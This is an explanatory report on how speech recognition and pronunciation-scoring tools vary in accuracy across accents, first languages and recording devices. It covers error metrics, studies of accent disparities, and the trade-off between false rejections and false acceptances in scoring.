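# Speech tools for language learning and accessibility: unequal accuracy across speakers, accents and recording devices

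## What do these speech tools do, and how is their accuracy counted?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Phones use it for dictation and search, and video platforms use it for captions. This report covers language-learning tools, which judge how somebody speaks, and accessibility tools, which turn speech into text or an action for people who cannot easily hear or type.

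In language learning, a Spanish speaker might practise English with a pronunciation app, which shows a sentence, records the learner reading it aloud and marks the mispronounced words. A candidate might take an automated speaking test, in which software grades spoken answers to questions. In accessibility, someone who can't use a keyboard because of a motor impairment might dictate emails and open programs by voice, and a deaf employee might follow a meeting through live captions. Unlike the other three users, the caption reader depends on other people's voices and laptops for accurate results.

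Spanish is the learner's first language (L1), the language a person grew up speaking, and English is a second language (L2), one learned later. An accent is a group's shared way of pronouncing a language. Everyone has one, so when engineers write of "accented speech" they usually mean an accent that was rare in their system's training data. Dysarthria is impaired speech caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles, for example in Parkinson's disease or cerebral palsy. Cerebral palsy can affect both the hands and the voice, so a person who badly needs dictation may also have a voice unlike those in the training data. The recording channel is everything between the mouth and the model, including the room, microphone, device software, compression and network.

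### From the mouth to the transcript

When somebody says "I would like three tickets please" to a phone at the far end of a kitchen table, the voice reaches the microphone directly and then again, a little later, as reflections off the walls and the fridge. These reflections are called reverberation. *Single Channel Blind Dereverberation of Speech Signals* (2025) explains that direct sound also weakens with distance, which makes background noise more prominent in the recording. To imitate a distant microphone, *Mega-ASR* (2026) adds reverberation, filters out high frequencies and then lowers the volume. The filtering can weaken the "th" in "three", a faint hiss with much of its energy at high frequencies, and without that hiss the word sounds a lot like "tree".

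Engineers compare the energy of a voice with that of background noise using the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). It is measured in decibels and equals ten times the base-10 logarithm of speech energy divided by noise energy. At 20 decibels the speech has a hundred times the energy of the noise, and at 0 they are equal. Microphones add their own noise, so two phones on the same table can record the same voice at different SNRs. *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, imitates phones and smart speakers by cutting frequencies below 70 hertz and adding a constant device noise. It then computes the SNR, counting the device noise as part of the noise, because a ratio fixed at the source is a poor guide to what arrives at the microphone.

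The device's software handles the sound next. According to *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing* (2026), video-call software typically compresses speech and then applies "enhancement", which suppresses noise, before sending it to the other side. Captioning software at the receiving end gets only the processed version. A program must also decide when a person has started and finished speaking. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of bias in speech systems, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that these programs assume the pauses of typical adult conversation and cut off people who pause for longer. If the speaker in the kitchen stops for a moment before "please", the word may never reach the recogniser. That error would result from both the software's rule about pauses and the speaker's timing.

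The recogniser first turns the sound into acoustic features. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes the usual method. The software cuts the recording into overlapping slices 25 milliseconds long, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and describes each slice with 80 or 128 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. An average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or 25 slices. The speaker's accent and the phone's microphone both affect these same numbers. None of the numbers represents accent alone, so an engineer can't remove accent by deleting some of them, and Lin and colleagues note that crude attempts to remove such traits from speech often damage what the system needs for its task.

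In one common design, a neural network (the encoder) condenses the features, and a second network (the decoder) writes the text piece by piece. If $X$ is the sound and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the pieces of text, the decoder computes

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, X)$$

The system predicts each new piece of text from the sound and the text so far. After "I would like", the word "three" is far more probable than "tree", and that can make up for a weak or missing "th". Many systems strengthen this effect by using a separate language model, trained only on text, to re-rank the candidate sentences.

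Accent also affects accuracy through the data the networks were trained on. Jurafsky and Martin write that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the dialect or variety in that data. This applies to grammar and word choice as well as sounds, because the decoder's next-word probabilities also come from the training data.

Live captioning and dictation tools also have to produce text while the person is still talking, but the standard encoder-decoder needs the whole recording before it can produce any. Designs that transcribe during speech produce text sooner but are somewhat less accurate.

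The output depends on the tool. Captions and dictation show the transcript. Voice control matches the transcript to an action, such as opening a program. A pronunciation scorer grades how a learner pronounces sounds, words or whole answers.

### Transcribing words and judging sounds

Now suppose the speaker is the Spanish-speaking learner, who meant "three" but said "tree". For a caption or an email, the best output is "three", the word the learner meant. In the pronunciation app, the same output is a failure, because it gives the learner credit for a sound they didn't make. In *Beyond Acoustic Sparsity and Linguistic Bias*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish recognition, which works out what a speaker intended despite imperfect sound, from mispronunciation diagnosis, which needs the sounds exactly as the speaker made them. Standard recognisers tend to "correct" learners' errors,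 according to *A Fusion-Aware Two-Stage Framework for Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis* (2026).

Geng and colleagues describe another way, besides context, that a recogniser can miss a learner's error. It occurs in models that label each slice of sound with either a speech sound or a blank and then merge the repeats. These models tend to put the label late in a sound and leave blanks before it. For example, a learner might start the vowel of "buy" like the vowel of "boy". Both vowels end in the same glide, so the model can attach the label for "buy" to that ending and leave the wrong beginning blank. The audio containing the mistake then has no effect on the result.

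A scorer usually has an advantage over a recogniser because it is given the words beforehand. *MuFFIN* (2025) notes that most research on automatic pronunciation assessment deals with reading aloud. The software aligns the recording with the expected sounds and computes how well each one fits, for instance with goodness of pronunciation (GOP), a score based on the probability a recogniser assigns to the expected sound.

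Microsoft sells a service of this type to the makers of learning apps. It scores accuracy (how closely the sounds match a native speaker's), fluency (the pauses between words) and completeness (the share of the text the learner read). It also scores stress, intonation and rhythm together, and can flag single words as omitted, inserted or mispronounced. Microsoft trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of native speech and states in its documentation that the score represents only similarity to those speakers. The score does not measure intelligibility, which is how much a listener understands of what a speaker says. A learner can sound very different from the native recordings and still be easy to understand. Microsoft also advises its customers to keep a human involved in formal examinations, because voice quality and background noise may affect the result.

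Geng and colleagues argue that giving a model the expected text can cause it to miss too many errors, because the text can override subtle acoustic evidence. Designers therefore need to use the text to select which sounds to check, while relying on the audio to identify the sounds the speaker made.

A test candidate who answers freely has no script. For unscripted speech, Microsoft's *Use pronunciation assessment* tells developers to leave out the reference text. The scorer then has to take the expected words from a transcript, which reverses the result in the "tree" example. If the transcript has "tree", the scorer compares the learner's "tree" with the correct pronunciation of "tree" and finds no error. If the transcription system has already used context to restore "three", the scorer can detect the "t" as an error. This follows from the logic of the comparison, but a particular product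 may handle it differently. A test that also marks grammar and vocabulary can mistake a plural "s" that the microphone missed for one the candidate forgot.

Some tutors use a simpler method. *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026) describes one design in which a recogniser transcribes the learner's speech and a large language model compares the transcript with the intended text, then writes feedback on every mismatch. This works only if the recogniser transcribes mispronounced words as wrong words. It may instead transcribe a mispronounced "three" as "three", which hides the error. It may also transcribe a correct "three" as "tree" because kitchen noise masks the "th", and the app then corrects a learner who made no mistake.

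### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). Software lines the transcript up with a reference, which is either the text the speaker read or a careful human transcription, and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. With $S$ substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted words, and $N$ words in the reference,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

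If a speaker says "I would like three tickets please" and the recogniser returns "I would like tree tickets", it has made one substitution ("tree" for "three") and one deletion ("please") in six words. The word error rate (WER) is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The WER does not show what caused the errors. The substitution may come from an accent, a distant microphone or a poor model, and the deletion from a pause or a network dropout.

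The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert any number of words. If the software got all six words right and then added eight that nobody said (a hallucination), the WER would be 8/6, or 133%. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, therefore prefers the match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator and so can't exceed 100%. Here it would be 8/14, or 57%. Most of the literature still uses WER, and a few very bad recordings can greatly increase the average.

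WER also depends on how the speech is written down. If the transcript has "3 tickets" and the reference has "three tickets", that counts as an error unless both are first put into the same format, a step called normalisation. Hesitations are harder to handle. McGuire notes that many recognisers leave out "um" and repeated words to make the text readable, and if the reference keeps them, every omission counts as a deletion. Second-language speakers hesitate a lot while they plan a sentence, so their WER can go up even when every meaningful word is correct.

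WER also gives every word the same weight. Missing "please" counts as much as missing "three", though only the second error changes how many tickets the speaker gets. According to Jurafsky and Martin, researchers generally agree that content words should count for more but have struggled to agree on a measure that suits every application. A voice command with one wrong word in five has a WER of 20% but may fail completely.

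A pronunciation scorer outputs a mark, so none of this applies to it directly. It is usually assessed by how closely its marks agree with those of human judges. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Pronunciation Assessment* lists this agreement and transcription accuracy among the things the service's performance depends on.

### Comparing groups

To compare a tool's accuracy across groups, researchers need a WER for each group, which they can calculate in more than one way. For example, a group might have two speakers, one who recorded 900 words with a WER of 5% and another who recorded 100 words with a WER of 25%. Pooling all the words gives a group WER of 7%, while averaging the two speakers' WERs gives 15%. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging within each speaker first, so that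 people who recorded more words don't dominate the group's result.

Two common measures compare accuracy between groups. The absolute gap is the word error rate (WER) of the worst-served group minus that of the best-served group, in percentage points. The max/min ratio is the worst-served group's WER divided by the best-served group's. The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, if a company updates its recogniser and two groups go from WERs of 5% and 12% to 2% and 6%, the gap shrinks from 7 points to 4, but the ratio grows from 2.4 to 3. Both groups are better off, but the company could truthfully cite the gap to show that the disparity fell, and a critic could cite the ratio to show that it rose.

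Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, prefer the ratio because it does not depend on scale, so doubling every group's WER leaves it unchanged. This makes it useful for comparing an easy test with a hard one, but it doesn't show how high the error rates are. Groups at 40% and 50% have a ratio of only 1.25, though the tool is close to useless for both, while 0.5% and 1.5% give a ratio of 3 for a difference of one word in a hundred. Ginjala and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish each group's WER alongside any relative measure. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, report both the gap and the ratio, since the two necessarily diverge when every group gets worse, and use the WER of the worst-served group as their main measure. For someone who dictates all day, the worst-served group's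 WER is probably the most useful measure, because a drop from 12 errors per hundred words to 6 halves the corrections, regardless of how other groups' results change.

Published "gaps" are not all calculated the same way, so the formula behind each one is worth checking. Herron and colleagues calculate the "WER gap" by expressing each group's deviation from the overall average as a percentage of that average, then subtracting the lowest value from the highest. If the two groups in the example have equal numbers of speakers, this figure rises from about 82 to 100, in line with the ratio between their error rates, even though the difference in percentage points falls.

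All these measures depend only on the groups at the two extremes, and a group with a handful of recordings can land at either extreme by luck. Researchers therefore set minimum group sizes and add statistical tests. For example, Ginjala and colleagues require 50 recordings per group, while Kolluri and colleagues ask for 200 recordings and half an hour of audio. Larger groups don't remove differences in recording conditions. Herron and colleagues warn that one group's recordings may contain more background noise than another's, in which case part of the gap comes from the recording channel.

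## How much does speech recognition vary with accent?

The best-known measurement comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The team, led from Stanford University, ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through the speech recognition products that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft then sold. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The companies have since replaced those products, so the figures are out of date. The method is still worth following because the team also tried to work out which part of the software was failing.

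### The 2020 Stanford study

The Black speakers lived in the rural community of Princeville, North Carolina; Rochester, New York; and Washington, DC. They used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own pronunciation and grammar, to varying degrees. The white speakers lived in two parts of California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets averaging 17 seconds and matched the two groups' snippets by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 per group.

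All five products did worse on the Black speakers than on the white speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest WERs, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. A transcript with a WER above 50% is hard to use at all, and 23% of the Black speakers' snippets exceeded that rate, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The results also varied a lot among the Black speakers. The median WER was 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington, but only 20% in Rochester, close to the 18% in Sacramento. A linguist counted AAVE features in 150 snippets and found the most per word in Princeville and the fewest in Rochester, so error rates were higher where speakers used more of these features. The average snippet had 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical ones.

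Recognisers at that time typically combined an acoustic model, which was trained on audio and identified likely speech sounds, with a language model, which predicted the words. Koenecke and colleagues checked the language model first. The vocabulary of Google's recogniser included at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and at least 98.6% of those the white speakers used, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap.

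The companies did not publish their language models, so the team tested prediction with three public ones. They calculated each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in the text. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, perplexity was 45 on the Black speakers' snippets and 55 on the white speakers'. The Black speakers' snippets were easier to predict, partly because they contained fewer different words. If only wording affected WER, it should have been lower for the Black speakers.

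The last test used 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged over the five products, the word error rate (WER) was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. The words were identical, so the difference came from the sound. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black speakers.

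The sound of a recording depends on the equipment as well as the speaker, which is a weakness of the study. Interviewers used cassettes in 2004 in Princeville, where error rates were highest, and digital equipment everywhere else. The team kept only recordings of generally good quality and thought any effect on the main results was unlikely to matter. The Washington interviews support that view, since they were recorded digitally in 2016 and still had a median WER of 31%. Region is harder to rule out as an explanation, because all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers lived in California.

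### Learners with different first languages

Many developers have since merged the separate parts into one network and trained it on far more audio. OpenAI, for example, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings. McGuire tested Whisper and four commercial recognisers on 24 learners of English, four from each of six first languages. The learners and four American speakers each read the same 100 short sentences of common words. Then 22 of the learners told a story from pictures. The table gives the lowest and highest average match error rate among the five recognisers. This rate is never higher than the WER.

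| First language | Reading aloud | Telling a story |
|---|---|---|
| US English | 0.6–0.8% | no speakers |
| Hindi | 2.0–3.9% | 4.0–8.3% |
| Korean | 3.3–6.1% | 5.3–8.6% |
| Spanish | 4.6–8.5% | 4.9–8.3% |
| Arabic | 4.7–8.2% | 4.8–9.2% |
| Chinese | 5.3–8.6% | 9.3–14.5% |
| Vietnamese | 12.1–16.5% | 8.6–13.5% |

On the reading task, the Vietnamese speakers' average error rate was about twenty times the Americans' and about five times the Hindi speakers'. The choice of recogniser made practically no difference for the Americans, but for the Vietnamese speakers the worst of the five products made over four more errors per hundred words than the best.

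With four people per language, one or two unusual voices can move a group's average. Among the Vietnamese speakers, the two men averaged 18.1% and the two women 10.5%. McGuire's analysis also leaves out English proficiency. If the Hindi speakers had used English more than the Vietnamese speakers had, some of the apparent effect of first language would come from practice.

In the storytelling task, the differences between first languages were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). This is weak evidence that they had disappeared, because only 22 people took part and first language still accounted for about 40% of the variation on McGuire's measure of effect size, down from 78% for reading. The recogniser made somewhat more errors on most groups' stories than on their reading, as one would expect with hesitant, unplanned speech, but somewhat fewer on the Vietnamese speakers' stories.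 These speakers may have avoided words they found hard to pronounce, and a story of about a minute also gives the recogniser much more context than a three-second sentence, but McGuire did not test either explanation.

McGuire says the two best recognisers reached human-level accuracy, with an average error rate of about 5.5% on the learners' reading. The human error rates in this comparison, 5% to 8%, come from paid online volunteers who transcribed other speakers reading newspaper articles and audiobooks. On McGuire's easier sentences, the same two recognisers had an error rate of 0.7% for the American speakers. People would have to transcribe the learners' recordings to show whether they understand these learners better than the software does.

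A larger comparison points to the same groups. *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, which Roll and Graham presented at a workshop on speech technology in education (SLaTE) in August 2025, reports results for ten models on seven collections of English speech. For NVIDIA's Canary-1B recogniser, they grouped speakers by how their first language uses pitch and stress. WER was about 10% for speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, in which pitch distinguishes words, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress accents. Roll and Graham call this more than double, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8.

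One plausible suggestion is that pitch and rhythm carried over from a tonal language may confuse recognisers, but grouping speakers by whether their first language is tonal can't isolate the effect of tone. Mandarin and Vietnamese also allow few consonants at the end of a syllable, and their speakers often weaken or drop final consonants in English. This makes "rice", "right" and "ride" hard to tell apart regardless of pitch. Comparing speakers of tonal languages that differ in their final consonants would help separate the two explanations.

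### Do newer and larger systems remove the problem?

Roll and Graham's main claim is that the disparity between native and second-language speakers grows as models improve. They measure it as the percentage by which the word error rate for second-language speakers exceeds the rate for native speakers. This is 244% for Whisper's smallest version and 504% for its medium version.

These percentages are averages over different collections for the two groups. The native speakers mostly read prepared text, while some of the L2 speakers were answering test questions, so part of the disparity comes from the task. The Speech Accent Archive gives a fairer comparison because everyone in it reads the same paragraph. Between Whisper's smallest version and the large one, the WER fell from 3.6% to 0.9% for native speakers and from 11.9% to 4.2% for L2 speakers. The gap between the groups shrank from 8.3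 points to 3.3, while the ratio of their error rates rose from 3.3 to 4.7. L2 speakers are better off with the larger model, but as Roll and Graham point out, native speakers' errors fell by a larger proportion.

This comparison covers different sizes of one model. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, instead compares 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings. For each set, it measures the gap between the highest average WER for any accent and the WER for a standard accent, usually mainstream American English. If progress removed the problem, that gap should shrink from release to release.

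The gap between accents shrank significantly in only two of the eight sets. One was L2-ARCTIC, the collection McGuire used, where even the best system for Vietnamese speakers left a gap of 10 points, in line with McGuire's results. The other contained accents of the British Isles, where the gap between Irish English and standard southern British English narrowed for several years and then widened again with the latest releases. With the newest system, which Meta released in November 2025, the gap was about 9 points, back to its average for the whole period.

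Some later systems were much less accurate than earlier ones for speakers with certain accents. The largest drop affected English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a language of Uganda. On one list of short sentences, their WER was 65 percentage points higher with MMS, a Meta system from 2023, than with a version of Whisper released earlier. Across all pairs of systems in which the later one did worse, WER on that list rose by an average of 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 for mainstream American speakers. The average increase was smaller for the standard accent in all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant in six of them.

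The "later" system here is a different company's product, not a new version of the same one. OpenAI made Whisper, and Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, so the 65-point drop would affect users only if their app's developer changed supplier. Picking the worst accent in each set, out of more than twenty in some sets, also favours large and erratic numbers. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the idea that users with unfamiliar accents only need to wait. Larger models often help them, as the Whisper figures show, but a newer system can be less accurate for them even if it is no worse for anyone its developers tested.

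Metzger and colleagues trace this to what developers choose to test. In the technical reports for these systems, they counted 61 evaluations on English test sets. Only 12 used a set designed with a variety of accents in mind, and the reports for four systems used none. Mainstream American English was always included. A team that adds languages to its recogniser will therefore notice if American English gets worse and fix it before release, but it won't notice a setback for an accent that isn't in its tests.

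An average score can hide poor accuracy on an accent even when the data include that accent. VoxPopuli, a collection of European speeches, has 1,800 hours of transcribed audio, of which 29 hours are English in 15 European accents. A system could fail badly on those 29 hours with little effect on its overall score.

Public rankings have started to change in this respect. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a set of tests for African-accented English, notes that researchers often measure progress by the Open ASR Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face maintains. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say that it compares more than 60 systems and that short English recordings still dominate the testing of recognisers.

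In May 2026 the leaderboard added 11 private test sets with American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that keeping the recordings private prevents companies from training on them. The leaderboard publishes one average for the American sets and one for all the others, rather than a score for each accent, so that developers can't tune a system to a single accent.

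This protects the test but limits what a user can learn from it. Two of the six non-American sets are Indian, and the rest are British, Canadian or Australian. A recogniser with a WER of 5% on those four sets and 14% on the two Indian sets would have a non-American average of 8%, and a school in Delhi could not see the 14% figure for Indian speakers. The default ranking also excludes the private sets, so a developer can still reach the top without doing well on them. The leaderboard added two more accents in November 2026 (Hugging Face, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026).

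### How an unfamiliar accent turns into errors

The first cause is the make-up of the training data. Recordings of L2 speakers with accurate transcripts are scarce and expensive, as McGuire notes, and even multilingual recognisers learn each language mainly from its native speakers. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all the recordings. If group $g$ supplies a share $\pi_g$ of them and $L_g$ is the network's average error on that group, training tries to minimise

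$$L = \sum_g \pi_g L_g$$

Suppose that 95% of the training recordings are in a mainstream accent and 5% are in another. An adjustment that lowers the error per recording by 0.1 for the first group and raises it by 1 for the second changes the average error by −0.095 + 0.05 = −0.045. Training therefore favours the adjustment, even though the error rises ten times as much for the minority accent as it falls for the mainstream one. When two accents conflict in this way, training favours the one with more recordings. A large network can often learn both, which is one reason larger models tend to help.

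The second cause is the sounds themselves. In the Southern Vowel Shift, for example, which is a feature of many accents in Appalachia and the wider American South, several vowels have shifted together. "Bite" loses the glide at the end of its vowel and sounds close to "baht". The vowel in "bait" starts lower in the mouth than it does elsewhere, so "bait" can sound like "bite" to an outsider. The vowel in "bet" has moved up towards the former position of the vowel in "bait".

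The speaker still keeps all these words apart, and so does a neighbour. A recogniser trained mostly on other accents has learned the wrong boundaries between them. How often this leads to an error depends on the context, because the probability of a word $w$ given the sound $X$ combines two things:

$$p(w \mid X) \propto p(X \mid w)\, p(w)$$

A recogniser's choice of word depends on how well the sound fits the word and how likely the word is in that context. (A single network doesn't calculate these separately, but both affect its output.) Suppose someone says "bait" in an accent that makes the sound four times as probable for "bite" as for "bait". In "put the bait on the hook", the other words might make "bait" a hundred times as probable as "bite", so overall "bait" is 25 times as probable and the recogniser gets it right. If the same person dictates only "bait" into a search box, where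 the two words are equally common, "bite" is four times as probable and the recogniser gets it wrong. An accent that causes very few errors in a long email can therefore cause many in voice commands, names and the one-word exercises of a pronunciation app.

Accents can merge two sounds as well as shift them. Many Southern US speakers pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike, and many Spanish-speaking learners do the same with "ship" and "sheep". Training on more recordings can help a recogniser identify a shifted vowel, but when a speaker pronounces two words the same way, the software has to guess from context which one was meant, as a human listener would.

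The third cause is a prediction strong enough to override what the speaker said. Koenecke and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave some AAVE sentences a much higher perplexity than their standard versions, meaning that it rated their wording as less likely. One speaker's "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". "Where they from" had 570, against 20 for "where are they from". A recogniser that makes similar predictions tends to add the missing verb, especially when noise has blurred the sound, so the transcript contains a word the speaker did not use. The same thing happens to anyone who says a rare word. The products of 2020 regularly transcribed "Humboldt", the Californian county where some of the white speakers lived, as "humble".

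In that study, word prediction could not explain the overall gap, because the Black speakers' sentences were on average easier to predict. Prediction may still matter for some uses, such as court transcripts, where a system that standardizes a witness's grammar changes the evidence even if the WER is low.

### Where the gaps are small and where they are large

Many gaps are now small in absolute terms when speakers read carefully in good recording conditions. In the Speech Accent Archive's 69-word paragraph, the large version of Whisper gets about three words wrong on average for L2 speakers and fewer than one for native speakers. The best recognisers in McGuire's test had an error rate of about 2% for Hindi speakers. Somebody dictating an email would hardly notice the difference between the groups, although the ratio of their error rates is about 3 in McGuire's test and nearly 5 in the archive.

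The gap for Vietnamese speakers is large on any measure. Even the best of McGuire's five recognisers got about one word in eight wrong when these speakers read simple sentences aloud. For the worst-served accents in Metzger and colleagues' tests, some of the latest systems still had similarly large gaps, around 10 points for scripted sentences and 20 for unscripted speech. The unscripted figure is rougher because the native speech the researchers recorded to accompany L2-ARCTIC was a single sample from one of their own team.

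Error rates are also high in the situations that language-learning tools are built for. Roll and Graham included recordings of learners on an online practice platform and in formal speaking assessments. The lowest WER among the ten models was 12.8% on the practice platform and 13.9% in the assessments, while a small, fast version of Canary had 24% and 39%. No native speakers did these tasks, so the effect of accent can't be separated from that of hesitation, weak grammar and poor microphones, which may account for much of the error. Software that marks the answers has to use the transcript, whatever caused its errors.

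## Do pronunciation scorers treat learners of different first languages alike?

Most pronunciation scorers contain a speech recogniser, so a learner's mark can be lower if the recogniser recognises their accent less accurately. Errors in a mark are harder to identify than errors in a transcript, which anyone can compare with the words the speaker said. A mark depends on a pronunciation standard, and teachers, test makers and software companies disagree about what that standard should be.

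### How software turns a voice into a mark

The simplest pronunciation score is the speech recogniser's confidence. A recogniser computes a probability for each piece of text it outputs. These probabilities tend to fall when speech is unclear, so their average gives a rough score. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) give this confidence as their example of an automated pronunciation feature in *Duolingo English Test*, the technical manual for an exam that universities use in admissions. They label it a measure of intelligibility, so the recogniser stands in for a human listener.

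Scoring pronunciation by a recogniser's probabilities works only if the voices it recognises poorly are also the ones people find hard to understand. McGuire's recognisers performed far worse on the Vietnamese speakers than on the Hindi speakers, but a listener who knows Vietnamese accents well might notice no such difference. Context also affects the probabilities, so a learner who uses an unusual word correctly may lose marks for pronunciation.

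Goodness of pronunciation (GOP) deals with one sound at a time. After alignment, each expected sound covers a run of short slices of audio, and its score is its mean log probability over those slices:

$$\text{GOP}(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(p \mid x_t)$$

Here $p$ is the expected sound, $T$ is the number of slices and $x_t$ is the audio in slice $t$. Suppose a learner reads "three" and the "th" covers ten slices. If the recogniser gives "th" a probability of 0.8 in every slice, the GOP is ln 0.8, or −0.22. If it gives 0.4, the GOP is −0.92. An app with a cut-off of −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5, accepts a "th" that scores −0.22 and reports one that scores −0.92 as an error.

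A recogniser that gives "th" a probability of 0.4 may still rank it as the most likely sound, for example if it gives "t" 0.35 and spreads the rest over other sounds. *MuFFIN* describes a common variant of the score that divides the likelihood of the expected sound by that of the most likely one. If "th" is the most likely sound, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learner passes. Two apps with the same recogniser can therefore score the same accented "th" differently.

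Taking the mean of logarithms also makes GOP sensitive to brief disturbances. If nine slices have a probability of 0.9 and a click on the line lowers the tenth to 0.001, the GOP is −0.79. The app then reports an error in a sound that was almost perfect.

A single cut-off for all learners can disadvantage those with some accents. Suppose the recogniser typically gives an acceptable "th" a probability of 0.8 for speakers of one first language but 0.55 for speakers of another, because few of them were in its training data. The corresponding scores, which are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, are −0.22 and −0.60. Both are above the cut-off, but the second is so close to it that ordinary variation will push many of that group's acceptable sounds below it.

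Newer scorers are neural networks trained on marks from human judges. *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Duolingo developed for its English test. The network averages the frames of speech, each about 20 milliseconds long, that belong to the same sound. It compares each sound with a learned representation of the expected one, then combines the sounds into words and the words into an utterance. The last layer outputs one number. Training adjusts all these stages so that the number matches the human mark.

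This lets a scorer learn that some deviations matter little to the judges, and account for stress and rhythm, which GOP ignores. The scorer can also learn anything else in a recording that correlates with low marks, such as an accent or a cheap microphone.

### Wrongly correcting a sound and wrongly passing one

A scorer makes a false rejection when it flags an acceptable sound, and a false acceptance when it passes an unacceptable one. After a false rejection, a learner may spend time practising a sound they could already pronounce acceptably, or change it for the worse. Geng and colleagues warn that such corrections frustrate learners and make the software less useful for teaching. After a false acceptance, the learner keeps making the error and finds out later, when somebody misunderstands them. In an exam, false rejections lower the mark and false acceptances raise it.

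Lowering the cut-off would make the app reject fewer correct sounds but accept more wrong ones. At −1.0 instead of −0.7, it would accept the "th" whose probability was 0.4.

In *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on L2-ARCTIC, the collection of learners' recordings that McGuire used. Each system transcribed the sounds it detected without access to the text, and the researchers compared its output with the collection's existing labels. They also had phonetically trained people relabel 100 of the recordings.

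| | Correct sounds flagged | Mispronounced sounds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scorer | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 8% | 65% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 5% | 72% |
| Trained people | 8% | 49% |

Learners pronounce most sounds correctly, so even an 11% false rejection rate produces many wrong corrections. If a learner produced 1,000 sounds and mispronounced 180, roughly the proportion that the benchmark's results imply for this collection, Microsoft's scorer would catch about 80 of the errors but also flag about 90 correct sounds. More than half of its corrections would be wrong.

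The people did only slightly better, which casts doubt on the labels as well as the software. Shi and colleagues found that many sounds in accented speech, especially vowels and voiceless consonants, lie between two categories, and that trained listeners disagree on how to label them. To get clearer cases, the researchers asked three native speakers with training in phonetics to mispronounce single words on purpose. On these recordings, Microsoft's scorer flagged 6% of the correct sounds and missed only 9% of the errors. It can evidently detect a plain substitution in a clearly spoken word, but learners' sentences contain many sounds that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

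Longer texts make false rejections more common relative to real errors. Shi and colleagues made synthetic recordings of the same mispronounced word alone, in a sentence and in a passage. Microsoft's scorer found and correctly identified the error about 80% of the time in all three. But the share of its flags that correctly identified the error fell from 71% for single words to 26% for sentences and 7% for passages, mainly because a passage has many more correct sounds to flag by mistake. An advanced learner who reads a page aloud and makes one or two errors would get mostly false corrections from a scorer like this.

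Giving a system the expected text did not consistently help. Comparing results across first languages would also require labels that show which sounds were acceptable. When a sound falls between two categories, whether it is acceptable depends on the standard.

### A native accent or intelligible speech?

One standard is closeness to native speakers' pronunciation, which Microsoft's scorer measures. This standard is practical because companies have far more recordings of native speakers than graded recordings of learners, the target is fairly stable, and some learners want to sound like native speakers.

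The other standard is intelligibility. Cai and colleagues describe a shift towards it in applied linguistics over recent decades, as people have come to use English with other second-language speakers as well as native ones. *Mispronunciation Detection Without L2 Pronunciation Dataset in Low-Resource Setting* (2025) adopts this standard for Finland Swedish, arguing that a native accent is an unrealistic goal for most learners. The system's developers also accept common features of the many Finland Swedish dialects, although they expect this to reduce its measured performance.

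If the standard is intelligibility, some pronunciation errors matter more than others. Linguists call the extent to which a contrast between two sounds distinguishes words its "functional load". The contrast between "l" and "r" separates many pairs, such as "light" and "right", while the contrast between the "th" of "thigh" and the "th" of "thy" separates very few. Cai and colleagues cite 2006 experiments by Munro and Derwing, in which listeners found speakers harder to understand when the speakers confused consonants with a high functional load. A scorer that counts every deviation equally will mark down a learner whose first language leads to many harmless ones.

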